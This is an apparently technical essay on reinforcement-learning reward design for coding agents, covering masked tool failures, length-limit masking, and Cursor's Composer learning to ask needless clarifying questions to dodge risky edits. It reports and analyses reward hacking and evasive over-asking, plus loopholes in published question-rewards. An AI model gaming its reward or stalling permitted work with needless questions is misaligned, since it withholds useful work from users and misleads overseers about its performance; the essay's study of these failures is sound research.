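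So whether the agent can make the failure more frequent matters more than who is to blame. If it can, dropping the data gives it a way to avoid being scored. It is usually best to return the error, let the agent continue, and score the final result. In the search example, an agent that falls back on its own knowledge during an outage still succeeds half the time. Using search is then worth 0.16 on average, and training favors it.

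Agents often fail to recover from tool errors. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested a tool-using model on temporary tool errors and examined 808 cases in which it failed to recover. In 53% of them, the model made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with a slightly altered argument. In the other 47%, it called no tool and often told the user to try again later. A version trained with varied disturbances had 702 failures, and it called no tool in 34% of them. In these cases, the software caused the original error and the model responded poorly to it, so labeling the whole rollout as the fault of one or the other would lose that distinction.

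A training system can usually tell whether the model or the environment caused a tool call to fail. Before running the call, it can compare the model's raw text with the tool's specification, and any mismatch is the model's error. If the text is valid but the call still fails, the system can repeat the identical call in a fresh copy of the environment to see whether it fails again. This is possible in Cursor's simulated environments but not on a customer's laptop. The timing of failures also helps, because an outage raises failures on easy and hard tasks within the same hour, whereas a learned habit should grow over successive checkpoints, mostly on hard tasks.

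Even the first check depends on the software. When Liu and colleagues left out the tag that closes a tool call, Prime-RL executed nothing, while slime and miles repaired the call and ran it. Changing the parser could therefore raise or lower the number of "broken" calls even if the model stayed the same.

### What Cursor has not disclosed

Cursor has not said how often Composer made broken tool calls, before or after the repair, or how long the problem lasted. It also hasn't said which version was affected, how anyone noticed, or what users saw. It is unclear whether an "example" was a whole rollout or a smaller piece of one. The A/B figures for Composer 1.5 cover real-time RL in general, so they don't show the effect of this repair alone.

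The regression tests may not have helped much. If the agent breaks its calls only on tasks that it would otherwise solve one time in five, and these tasks make up a tenth of a benchmark, its score falls by only two percentage points.

The missing numbers also make it hard to tell whether the discard rule explains why broken calls clustered on hard tasks. Xue and colleagues' work suggests a cause other than gaming: hard tasks often take more turns, and a model's text can degrade as tool output accumulates. This could have produced the first broken calls, which the discard rule then made more common, or it could explain the clustering by itself. The success of the repair doesn't show which happened, because a penalty would reduce broken calls from either cause. Better evidence that the discard rule contributed would be a rate of broken calls that rose from checkpoint to checkpoint on hard tasks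 while the rule was in force, but stayed flat on easy ones. Cursor may have seen this in its logs, but it has not published it.

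## Runs that hit the length limit

Every team also stops attempts that exceed a set number of tokens, turns or minutes, mainly to save computing time. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a batch in which 80% of attempts finish within 64,000 tokens, but the next round has to wait for one that needs 128,000.

An attempt that hits the length limit usually has no final answer to grade. Designers can score it as a failure or exclude it from the training update (masking). They can also subtract a penalty that starts before the limit and grows as the attempt approaches it.

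Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) popularized masking in *DAPO*, an open recipe for training models to reason. By default, their system penalized cut-off attempts. They argued that this adds noise, because sound reasoning can lose reward merely for being long, and the penalty may train the model as if the reasoning were wrong. They therefore tried masking these attempts, which means leaving them out of the update.

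They also proposed a graded penalty, which they add to the usual reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. With their settings, an attempt of ℓ tokens receives

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le 16{,}384 \\ -\dfrac{\ell - 16{,}384}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < \ell \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \ell > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

The model can write at most 20,480 tokens, so an attempt that reaches that limit without an answer loses the full point. The table compares the total rewards.

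| Attempt | Cut-off scored as failure | Cut-off masked | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after 12,000 tokens | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Correct after 18,432 tokens | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong after 12,000 tokens | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| No answer by 20,480 tokens | −1 | no update | −2 |

Yu and colleagues added their techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Masking, added first, raised accuracy from 30% to 36%, and the graded penalty, added third, raised it from 38% to 41%. With all the techniques, accuracy reached 50%.

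That final score is not evidence for masking. verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for running DAPO on the verl training library, says most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without masking because it somehow overlaps with the graded penalty. A practitioner who blogs as kalomaze objects in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that the two are quite different, because the penalty discourages long attempts and masking removes that discouragement.

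### How running long can become a way out

As with Cursor's discarded tool calls, a masked attempt counts as an average one. DAPO compares several attempts at the same problem, which removes most of the resulting incentive, but two details complicate this.

Kalomaze points out that DAPO-style masking calculates the advantages before it drops the over-long attempts. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, of which six are right, six are wrong and four hit the limit. If right answers score +1, and wrong answers and over-long attempts both score −1, the average reward is −0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.25 and each wrong one −0.75. Once the system drops the four over-long attempts, the remaining advantages add up to +3, so training nudges the model toward finishing.

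The nudge is weak. In the two-action model used earlier, with finishing and running over as the actions, it is a quarter as strong as it would be if the four over-long attempts stayed in the update, because they make up a quarter of the group. If only 1% of attempts ran over, it would be 1% as strong. If the system dropped the over-long attempts before taking the average, there would be no nudge.

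The average reward for a problem, which serves as the baseline, can be far from the average reward for the situation the model is in. Suppose an attempt is stuck after 15,000 tokens, and answering now has a 10% chance of being right, for an average reward of −0.8. That is 0.55 below the baseline of −0.25, so training makes answering in such situations less likely, and some of the lost probability goes to carrying on. Carrying on to the limit brings no penalty, because the system drops the attempt. If the system instead scored it as −1, carrying on to the limit would be 0.75 below the baseline, and answering would be the better choice.

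So masking can favor continuing to the length limit when an attempt is going badly, even if it slightly favors finishing overall. Experiments would be needed to show how these effects balance in practice.

### Masking helps most when the limit is low

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) provides the most systematic comparison of training with and without masking. NVIDIA trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens (1K is about a thousand), and tried each stage both ways. At 8K, about 30% of attempts initially exceeded the limit, and masking clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16K and had practically disappeared by 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking did better and gave more concise answers.

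The table shows the results of the 32K stage, in percent. NVIDIA tested both versions at the length limit they had trained under and at twice that limit.

| Benchmark | Masked, 32K | Not masked, 32K | Masked, 64K | Not masked, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

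The gaps on the two AIME competitions are small. NVIDIA puts the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, which covers only the randomness of the answers, not differences between training runs. The three-point gap on the newer set of coding problems is harder to dismiss as noise. Both versions started from a model trained with masking in the earlier stages, so the experiment supports switching masking off late, not training without it from the start.

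Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba found much the same with 8-billion-parameter models in *Part I*, a comparison of popular training techniques. Masking helped substantially at a limit of 8K tokens and much less at 20K. Their explanation is that many attempts cut off at 8K are orderly reasoning that needed more room, while more of those cut off at 20K are repetitive text that would never have ended. A model loses little if training counts that repetitive text as a failure.

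This evidence suggests that masking helps mainly when the limit is too low. Yu and colleagues saw a gain from masking at a limit of about 20K tokens, but they started from a model with no training in long reasoning, so the same limit may have affected it differently.

At the start of one of the Skywork team's 8K runs, about 40% of attempts ran over the limit, an even larger share than at NVIDIA. Yet the team found no clear gain from masking, according to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. However, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one form of masking under which accuracy on the attempts that finished kept rising.

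Accuracy on finished attempts can mislead because it can rise even when the model solves no more problems. Suppose a model finishes 80 of 100 attempts and gets 60 right, which is 75% of finished attempts. Later it finishes only 70 and still gets 60 right, which is 86%. It has stopped finishing ten attempts that it used to get wrong, which is what we would see if it were learning to keep going until it hit the length limit on hard problems.

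### What happens to length

Without masking, models tend to adapt to the limit. In *PAEC* (2026), the limit was only 3,072 tokens, and a cut-off attempt could not reliably earn a positive reward. About a tenth of attempts exceeded the limit at first, and the share fell during training.

Du and colleagues saw output length increase rapidly when they used masking, which they call undesirable but give no figures for. They also found that a graded penalty for over-long attempts performed about as well as scoring them zero, like wrong answers, so they chose the zero score because it was simpler.

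However, a model that writes more after masking may be reasoning better, at least up to a point. When Du and colleagues raised the limit from 32K to 128K tokens, while still counting over-long attempts as wrong, their model's average score on two sets of competition problems rose from 62.9% to 71.5%.

In the Alibaba results, masking made answers longer at 20K but shorter at 8K. Liu and colleagues also measured the share of over-long attempts that were stuck in repetition. Without masking, this share rose during training in models that had already learned to follow instructions; with masking, it dropped and stayed low. This is evidence against the crudest form of gaming, in which a model pads its output with loops until it reaches the length limit, but a model could still keep producing plausible reasoning that it has no good way to finish.

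In the closest thing to a direct test, Li, Huang and colleagues from Microsoft Research (*Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, 2026) trained models on coding problems and varied the share of over-long attempts that they masked. The more they masked, the faster the output grew and the closer to the limit it settled. Because they changed the masking rate deliberately, this is good evidence that masking causes output to grow. But masking 30% of eligible attempts made output grow about as fast as masking all of them, so the effect was not proportional. Neither better reasoning nor gaming obviously explains why masking 30% was enough.

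Masking every over-long attempt made accuracy rise quickly and then fall quickly. Li and colleagues got better final results by masking an over-long attempt only if it had not already given a wrong answer and its last 128 tokens did not repeat the 128 before them. Even then, they masked only a random portion of the attempts that qualified. Masking therefore does not protect a model that loops until the limit, and it protects one that keeps reasoning only some of the time.

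Hugging Face's Open-R1 project saw a similar rise and fall. According to kalomaze, the project had called masking essential to stability, then found that training rewards rose while test scores fell. It later reported that larger batches solved the problem. Kalomaze suspects that masking was the cause, because harder problems usually need longer reasoning and masking removes many of those longer attempts from training, but concedes that too many other things varied to prove it.

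### Timeouts and empty turns

Agents can also run out of turns or time. When Together AI and the Agentica team built the coding agent *DeepSWE* (2025), they masked every rollout that filled the model's context, used up its steps or took more than 20 minutes.

Their main reason for masking was to prevent undeserved rewards, almost the opposite of DAPO's concern about undeserved penalties. An agent may fix a bug in its first ten steps without realizing it, then change random files until it runs out of steps. If the tests still pass, training rewards the aimless edits along with the fix. With masking, an agent can earn a reward only if it deliberately submits its work.

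In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. The developers show this only as a curve, and they did not try the obvious alternative of giving zero to any rollout that ends without a submission. Like masking, this would withhold undeserved rewards, but it would also count the rollout as a failure, so the agent would gain nothing by running until it hit the limit.

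During training with the mask, the agent wrote less per step but took more steps. Together AI presents this as a benefit because the agent spreads its reasoning over more steps. But an agent that had learned to keep going until it hit the step limit on hard bugs would also take more steps. The published curve averages over all tasks, and there is no matching curve for training without the mask, so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

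The concern in DAPO about interrupting good work may also matter less for this kind of agent. When Together AI raised the maximum context from 32K to 128K tokens at test time, the agent's score improved by at most two percentage points. It seems that few of the attempts that hit the 32K limit were close to a solution.

The case for masking is stronger for the empty turns, or "void turns," described earlier. Xue and colleagues argue that penalizing rollouts that contain them pushes the model toward answering in one turn, where less can go wrong. The model may reason well for three turns and fail in the fourth, but a single negative reward at the end discourages all four. Scoring every failure would thus teach the agent to avoid tools.

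They also tried removing the unstable text more directly, such as by dropping rollouts with very improbable tokens. Those filters did not stabilize training, but dropping rollouts with empty turns did. However, an empty turn is the easiest of these exits, since a model can produce one by ending its turn too soon. The benchmark gain reported earlier doesn't show whether any of this happened, because the baseline had no tools.

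Cursor reviewed much of this literature for Composer 2. It tried masking over-long rollouts at small scale, saw no benefit and left them in the update. It has not published the figures or said what reward an over-long rollout receives. (Cursor's reference list credits the Alibaba finding to a different paper, whose first author is also called Liu.)

Cursor also made the problem rarer. When Composer's context fills up, the model writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that, so a long task can still reach a result that Cursor can grade. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote along the way, including the summaries, so training favors summaries that helped solve the task and discourages ones that lost important information.

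### Longer reasoning or an exit?

These studies show that masking can make output longer, but not that models learned to exploit the mask. Scoring cut-off attempts as failures discourages long reasoning, both good and bad, so length could grow simply because masking removes that penalty.

When NVIDIA doubled the length limit in a test, the masked model's scores rose by 2.2, 2.2, 1.5 and 0.6 points on the four benchmarks, and the other model's by 1.6, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7. The masked model gained slightly more on three of the four, as one would expect if some of its unfinished attempts were real work, but the differences are too small to be more than weak evidence.

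A better experiment would train three copies of one model with a nominal limit of 8K tokens:

- The first copy masks attempts that run over.
- The second scores them as failures.
- The third lets them continue to 32K and scores whatever answer they reach, with no answer counting as a failure.

The third copy isn't penalized for good reasoning that runs past 8K, but it still gets a failing score for a hopeless attempt. If the first and third copies run past 8K equally often, it's probably because both benefit from longer reasoning. If the first does so more often, and mainly on problems that the original model rarely solved, it has probably learned to avoid failing scores by running long enough to be masked.

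Another check would take less compute because it requires no new training. Researchers could take cut-off attempts from successive checkpoints of a masked run, let each continue to 32K tokens, and measure the share that reach a correct answer. If that share fell steadily on problems of equal difficulty, it would suggest that the model was increasingly hitting the limit on attempts that weren't heading toward a correct answer.

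## Clarifying questions instead of risky edits in Composer

An agent can also avoid a bad score by asking the user a question. This is harder to recognize as gaming than a broken tool call, because good programmers ask questions too. Cursor ran into this problem while training Composer on real user interactions.

Jackson and colleagues explain that part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous and to avoid over-eager editing. But because of "a particular quirk" in the reward function, the incentive to ask "never reverses", and without intervention the editing rate falls steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the behavior.

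Cursor has not described the quirk or the new formula. In its written account, it also doesn't say how far the editing rate fell, how long the problem lasted, which version of Composer had it, or whether users found the questions annoying.

The three measures that Cursor reported for Composer 1.5 could all improve while an agent edits less. Suppose an agent makes 90 edits and users keep 63 of them, or 70%. It then starts asking questions in place of the 30 riskiest edits, 15 of which users would have kept. Users now keep 48 of 60 edits, or 80%, but they get 15 fewer useful edits. Latency may also fall, because writing a question is usually quicker than writing and testing code, and complaints may fall if users simply answer the questions. Nothing in Cursor's post suggests that its published gains came about this way, but ruling it out would require the editing rate over the same period.

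### When a question is worth asking

A simple model shows how a reward can produce too many questions. It is an illustration, not a reconstruction of Cursor's formula. Let p be the chance that an edit made now is good, and p′ the chance once the user has answered a question. A good edit earns a, a bad one costs c, and the question itself costs k, which stands for the interruption and the delay. The average rewards are

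$$\text{edit now: } ap - c(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{ask, then edit: } ap' - c(1-p') - k$$

Subtracting the first from the second shows that asking pays when

$$(p' - p)(a + c) > k$$

The gain and the loss appear as a sum because turning a bad edit into a good one both earns a and avoids c.

With a = c = 1 and k = 0.1, a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of a good edit by more than five percentage points. If it would raise the chance from 0.90 to 0.92, asking adds 0.04 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.1, so the agent should edit. The agent should ask if the question would raise the chance from 0.50 to 0.90, because the gain is then 0.8.

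The earlier invoice bug, where the code counted months from zero, resembles the 0.90 case, so asking the developer to confirm the fix would add almost nothing. But if the company sends invoices in February for work done in January, a developer who says the page shows the wrong month could want either month. A short question would settle which one, while a wrong guess would put a plausible but wrong month on every invoice.

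The agent should also consider what it could find out by itself. If reading a billing setting in the codebase would raise the chance from 0.50 to 0.88, and the user's answer would raise it to 0.90, asking adds only two percentage points and makes the user do research the agent could have done.

Whether to ask also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the penalty for a bad action is 9 instead of 1, the same improvement from 0.90 to 0.92 is worth 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the agent should ask. So a question that would be a nuisance before a one-line edit can make sense before the agent deletes a database.

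Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work more in the background, perhaps returning to the user only every few hours. On these longer tasks, a question may hold up the work until the user comes back, but a wrong assumption at the start can waste hours of work.

### Why the incentive might never reverse

If questions carry no penalty, k is zero and any improvement in p justifies asking one. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% chance of a good edit and each answer halves the remaining chance of a bad one. With a = c = 1, the first four questions raise the expected reward by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.06. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the agent asks three and then edits, with a 94% chance of success. With no penalty, it never has a reason to stop asking, because even after ten questions, when the chance of a bad edit is about 0.05%, an eleventh would still raise the expected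 reward.

Cursor's remark about code that Composer didn't write suggests a different mechanism, in which the agent asks a question, scores zero and never makes the edit. But a zero score alone would not explain why the incentive never reverses, because under the threshold rule from Cursor's autocomplete model, an agent with a = c = 1 would still edit whenever its chance of success was above 50%.

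A reward that counts only bad edits would explain it. If users' deletions lower the reward but kept edits don't raise it, an edit can score at most zero, so a question that scores zero is always the safer choice. The table compares these possibilities by showing the average reward for editing now minus the average reward for asking, so negative numbers favor asking. The last two columns again assume that the user's answer halves the chance of a bad edit.

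| Chance that an edit now is good | Question scores zero, no edit follows | Same, but only bad edits count | Free question, then edit | Question costing 0.1, then edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 95% | +0.9 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The two middle columns match only because of the numbers chosen here. In both, asking wins in every row, and it would still win at 99%.

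Another possible explanation is that a rule excludes turns where the model asks a question from the training update. As with the broken tool calls, the model could then avoid the riskiest edits first and later avoid safer ones too. Cursor's description is too brief to show which of these mechanisms was responsible.

If a developer closes the window after the agent asks a question, no edit follows and the agent scores zero. Suppose one user in ten does this. On a task where the agent's edit would have averaged 0.8, each question then lowers its expected score by 0.08, which discourages asking. But on a task where the edit would have averaged −0.6, the agent scores higher when the user leaves, so the chance of that happening encourages it to ask.

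The fix depends on why the reward favored questions. Cursor could add a penalty for questions if they had none, or reward good edits if only bad ones counted. Either change can go too far. With a penalty of 1 per question, the agent in the 0.50 to 0.90 case would edit immediately, because asking first would raise its expected reward from the edit by only 0.8. Half of its edits would then be bad, which is the over-eager editing Cursor was also trying to avoid.

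### Caution or evasion

A low editing rate doesn't show whether an agent is asking necessary questions or avoiding difficult edits. Suppose two agents each receive 100 requests, 30 of them ambiguous. A careful agent asks about the ambiguous requests and makes edits for the other 70. An evasive agent guesses what the ambiguous requests mean and asks about 30 others that are clear but difficult. Both have an editing rate of 70%. The rate can also fall because users start requesting explanations or plans, which need no edit.

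Cursor could watch the editing rate change over time, which is somewhat better evidence than a single low rate. New checkpoints came out every few hours, and users' requests probably don't become much more ambiguous over a few days. The editing rate also stabilized after Cursor changed the reward. Together, these facts make the reward the most likely cause of the fall in editing. But a stable rate can still be too high or too low, and some of the questions that disappeared may have been useful.

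To measure how much the answers to the agent's questions help, a company could run a small experiment. On a random 1% of the occasions when the agent is about to ask, the software would tell it to go ahead with its best guess. The share of good edits among these guesses estimates p, and the share among edits that follow an answer estimates p′. The questions are worth asking if these figures are 50% and 90%, but most of them aren't if the figures are 90% and 92%. If the gap shrank from checkpoint to checkpoint while the number of questions rose, that would be strong evidence of evasion.

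The comparison would have to include users who never answered. Otherwise, those who answered might mostly be patient users with easy tasks, and the questions would look more useful than they were. The company would also have to limit the experiment to edits that users can easily undo, because some of the guesses will be wrong.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example was a model that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It also called for extra care with tool calls that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* puts more weight on getting on with the work. When an agent's instructions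 leave gaps, OpenAI expects the model to fill in the details itself while carefully controlling side effects.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, the model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with the user when they might not endorse the request on reflection.

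The new examples give more detail about where OpenAI sets the boundary. Those in the table come from thezvi's post and two news reports, Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

| Situation | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A user who wanted help resisting impulse orders of sweets requests a chocolate fondant | Ask once, then order if the user confirms |
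| The same user orders cupcakes for a child's class | Order without asking |
| A regular supplier sends an invoice under $5,000, and the user has approved such payments in advance | Pay without asking |
| The supplier's bank details have changed since last month | Stop |
| A user orders pad thai, and an old order email mentions a severe peanut allergy | Ask before ordering whether to add a note |
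| A user wants to compare job offers and has previously mentioned wanting predictable hours | Use that priority, but say so and allow corrections |

Most of these fit the cost-of-a-question model. Changed bank details are a common sign of fraud, so they lower the chance that paying is right and make a mistake expensive. The user has already approved ordinary invoices, so the model would learn nothing new by asking about one. Clubic describes a similar arrangement for a business trip to London, where the model first proposes a $4,000 budget limit and a 24-hour deadline and must then stay within them, so that one question at the start replaces several smaller ones.

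The job-offer example adds an option that the simple model leaves out, which is to make an assumption, state it, and carry on. Stating the assumption doesn't make it more likely to be right, but a mistake does less harm because the user can spot and correct it. Suppose an edit has an 80% chance of being good, and stating the assumption reduces the penalty for a bad one from 1 to 0.2. The edit is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 on average, compared with 0.6 without the stated assumption. Asking a question that carries a penalty of 0.1 and raises the chance to 90% would be worth 0.7, which is better than editing without comment but worse than editing with a stated assumption.

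Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. For instance, pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts, so almost any sensible assistant would mention the allergy. This matters for training because an agent that has learned to ask too often could pass all the clear cases and still bother users whenever a question would help only slightly.

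According to thezvi, Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude emphasizes character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says the company trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. The paper treats recognizing uncertainty as a safety property, alongside permission systems and human oversight.

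Cursor's stated aims for Composer are close to those of both companies, but its reward still encouraged the opposite behavior. A phrase like "as appropriate" doesn't specify the penalty for asking a question, whereas a reward function always sets one, even if it is zero. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's study of about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, offers some of the few measurements from real use. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. As tasks became harder, the agent's own stops also rose faster than users' interruptions, and it asked more often than users interrupted.

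The study's text doesn't state how often Claude Code asks questions overall, but it reports that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If the comparison between questions and interruptions also holds turn by turn, Claude Code probably asks a question in at least one turn in 20, though this is a rough inference.

Anthropic takes the rise in clarifying questions with task complexity as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. This is reasonable, because an answer should help most on tasks that the agent would otherwise get wrong. But Composer's gaming would produce the same pattern, since difficult edits are also the risky ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the results. The study doesn't report whether the answers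 led to better work, which would help to separate the two explanations.

The reasons for stopping are more informative, although Claude itself classified them. Anthropic lists the most common ones:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
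| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Requests for credentials are the least suspicious, because the agent often can't proceed without them. Needless questions could most easily go unnoticed in the largest category, which covers choices between approaches. Some of these choices depend on the user's preferences, such as whether to add a new library. In other cases one approach is plainly better, and the agent could have taken it without asking. The published categories don't separate the two kinds of question.

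In a separate Anthropic sample of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Software engineering made up only about half of those agents' work, so the share in Claude Code may differ. If it is similar, the risk of permanent damage justifies few of the stops, and most questions are worthwhile only if they prevent wasted work.

Anthropic also found signs that its models could do more without help. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models and the product were improving at the same time, so this doesn't show that the earlier interventions were unnecessary.

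Some users may have wanted more questions. When people interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. A well-timed question might have gotten some of that information before the agent went wrong. An agent can therefore ask needless questions and fail to ask useful ones in the same session, and a target for the total number of questions would fix neither problem.

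## Experiments that reward useful questions and charge for needless ones

Cursor has not said how it changed Composer's reward to stop the needless questions, but several research groups have published rewards for the same problem. They take a complete task description, remove some of the details, and give the full version to a language model that plays the user. The researchers therefore know in advance which questions are worth asking, but Cursor can't know this when a real developer types a request.

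### Precision and recall

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) prepared 300 tasks, half coding and half database queries. Each contains three to five "blockers", gaps or contradictions that the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing. One task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". They kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and usually solved it when given all the missing details.

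Agents discover many blockers only once they start working. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the missing detail, and otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question". Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that those questions uncover. The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

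$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has three blockers. An agent asks ten questions, and two of them uncover one blocker each. Its precision is 0.20, its recall is 0.67 and its Ask-F1 is about 0.31. An agent that asks only the two good questions has an Ask-F1 of 0.80.

| On a task with three blockers, the agent asks | Precision | Recall | Plain average | Ask-F1 |
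|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 2 useful | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 2 questions, both useful | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 1 question, useful | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 50 questions, 3 useful | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

Under a plain average, the agent that asks 50 questions would score higher than the one that asks ten. The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so high recall can't make up for very low precision.

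Ask-F1 also sets an implicit price for each question. If h useful questions out of q each uncover a different one of b blockers, the score simplifies to 2h/(q + b). One more question, with a chance p of uncovering a new blocker, raises the expected score when

$$\frac{2(h+p)}{q+1+b} > \frac{2h}{q+b}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{h}{q+b}$$

The right-hand side is half the agent's current score. The agent with two good questions should ask a third only if that question has more than a 40% chance of being useful, but for the agent with ten questions the threshold is only about 15%. The threshold therefore depends on how well the agent has asked so far, and not on how much the question would bother the user.

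Other rules prevent obvious tricks. A request to explain everything counts as irrelevant because it doesn't identify a specific gap, and a question that covers several blockers gets credit for only one. But the formula, as written, seems to count a repeated question as relevant. If the agent with ten questions asked one of its relevant questions eight more times, its precision would rise to 10/18 and its Ask-F1 to 0.61.

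Trinh and colleagues' training reward doesn't have this loophole. The agent earns 0.3 for each question that targets a blocker and loses 0.1 for each one that is irrelevant or repeats a question it has already resolved. At the end, it also earns a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it found. In the example, the agent earns 0.47 for asking all ten questions, 1.27 for asking only the two good ones, and nothing for asking none.

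The penalty for a wasted question is lenient. With three blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.33 = 0.63 and a wasted question loses 0.1, so by the threshold rule from Cursor's autocomplete model, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 14% chance of being useful. That may suit a model that asks too little, but the penalty would need to be larger for one that already asks too much.

Although the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent solves the task, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more tasks and asked better questions. Training on database queries also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than what to ask in one kind of task. However, each test set had only 30 tasks.

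### Charging for the user's effort

Some questions take the user a few seconds to answer and others take an hour. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set the penalty for each question accordingly. Their agent receives a bug report and has to find the functions that need changing. In the test set, they shortened the reports from an average of 194 words to 11. GPT-5-Nano plays the user and can see the original report.

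| Kind of question | Effect on reward |
|---|---|
| Low effort: the original report contains the answer | +0.05 in total if all questions are of this kind |
| Medium effort: the user thinks about it but doesn't know | −0.1 each |
| High effort: the user would have to search the code or documentation | −0.5 each |

The agent also earns reward for finding the right functions and for respecting the simulated user's preferences, such as asking one question at a time.

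In preliminary experiments, an agent trained without the penalties or the bonus asked 4.65 questions per task, about half of them good. With the penalties, it asked 0.81, and 90% were good. Needless questions fell from about 2.3 per task to under 0.1, but good ones also fell, from 2.4 to 0.7. Adding the bonus raised good questions to 1.0. The results don't show whether the good questions that went unasked would have helped.

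In the main experiment, penalizing questions lowered the agent's task score only slightly. The agent scored 56.3 out of 100 for finding the right functions, compared with 56.8 for a version trained only on that task and 38.6 for the untrained model. Its sessions took little effort from the user 76% of the time, compared with 42% for the version trained only on the task. The effort measure also discourages guessing. If the agent asks nothing about a vague request and gets the answer wrong, the session counts as high effort, because the user has to find and fix the mistake.

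The published training formula has a loophole. It limits each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts, so a completely failed attempt scores zero no matter how many high-effort questions the agent asked.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success, and a high-effort question would raise it to 30%. If success earns 1 and we ignore the smaller terms, asking would average 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 without the limit, which is worse than the 0.1 for working alone. With the limit, a failure after the question earns 0 instead of −0.5, so asking averages 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is better than working alone. The penalty is therefore weakest on hard tasks, where the agent usually has no reward to lose. High-effort questions stayed rare during training with simulated users, so there is no sign that the trained agent exploited this loophole.

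### Questions that users can answer

Even a question about missing information is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests coding agents on bug reports with missing details and gives them a simulated reporter to question. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, two of whom also worked on *Ambig-SWE*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes questions. GPT-5 answers them from the full bug report, and a separate coding agent uses the answers to fix the bug.

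Using the success of the fix as the reward would require a full run of the coding agent for every set of questions, which costs too much. The researchers instead score the questions in four stages:

1. Does the report already contain the answer?
2. Are the questions specific to this bug, or could they fit almost any report?
3. Could the user answer them, judging by the full report?
4. Do they ask for the kinds of information that matter most for fixing bugs, such as error messages?

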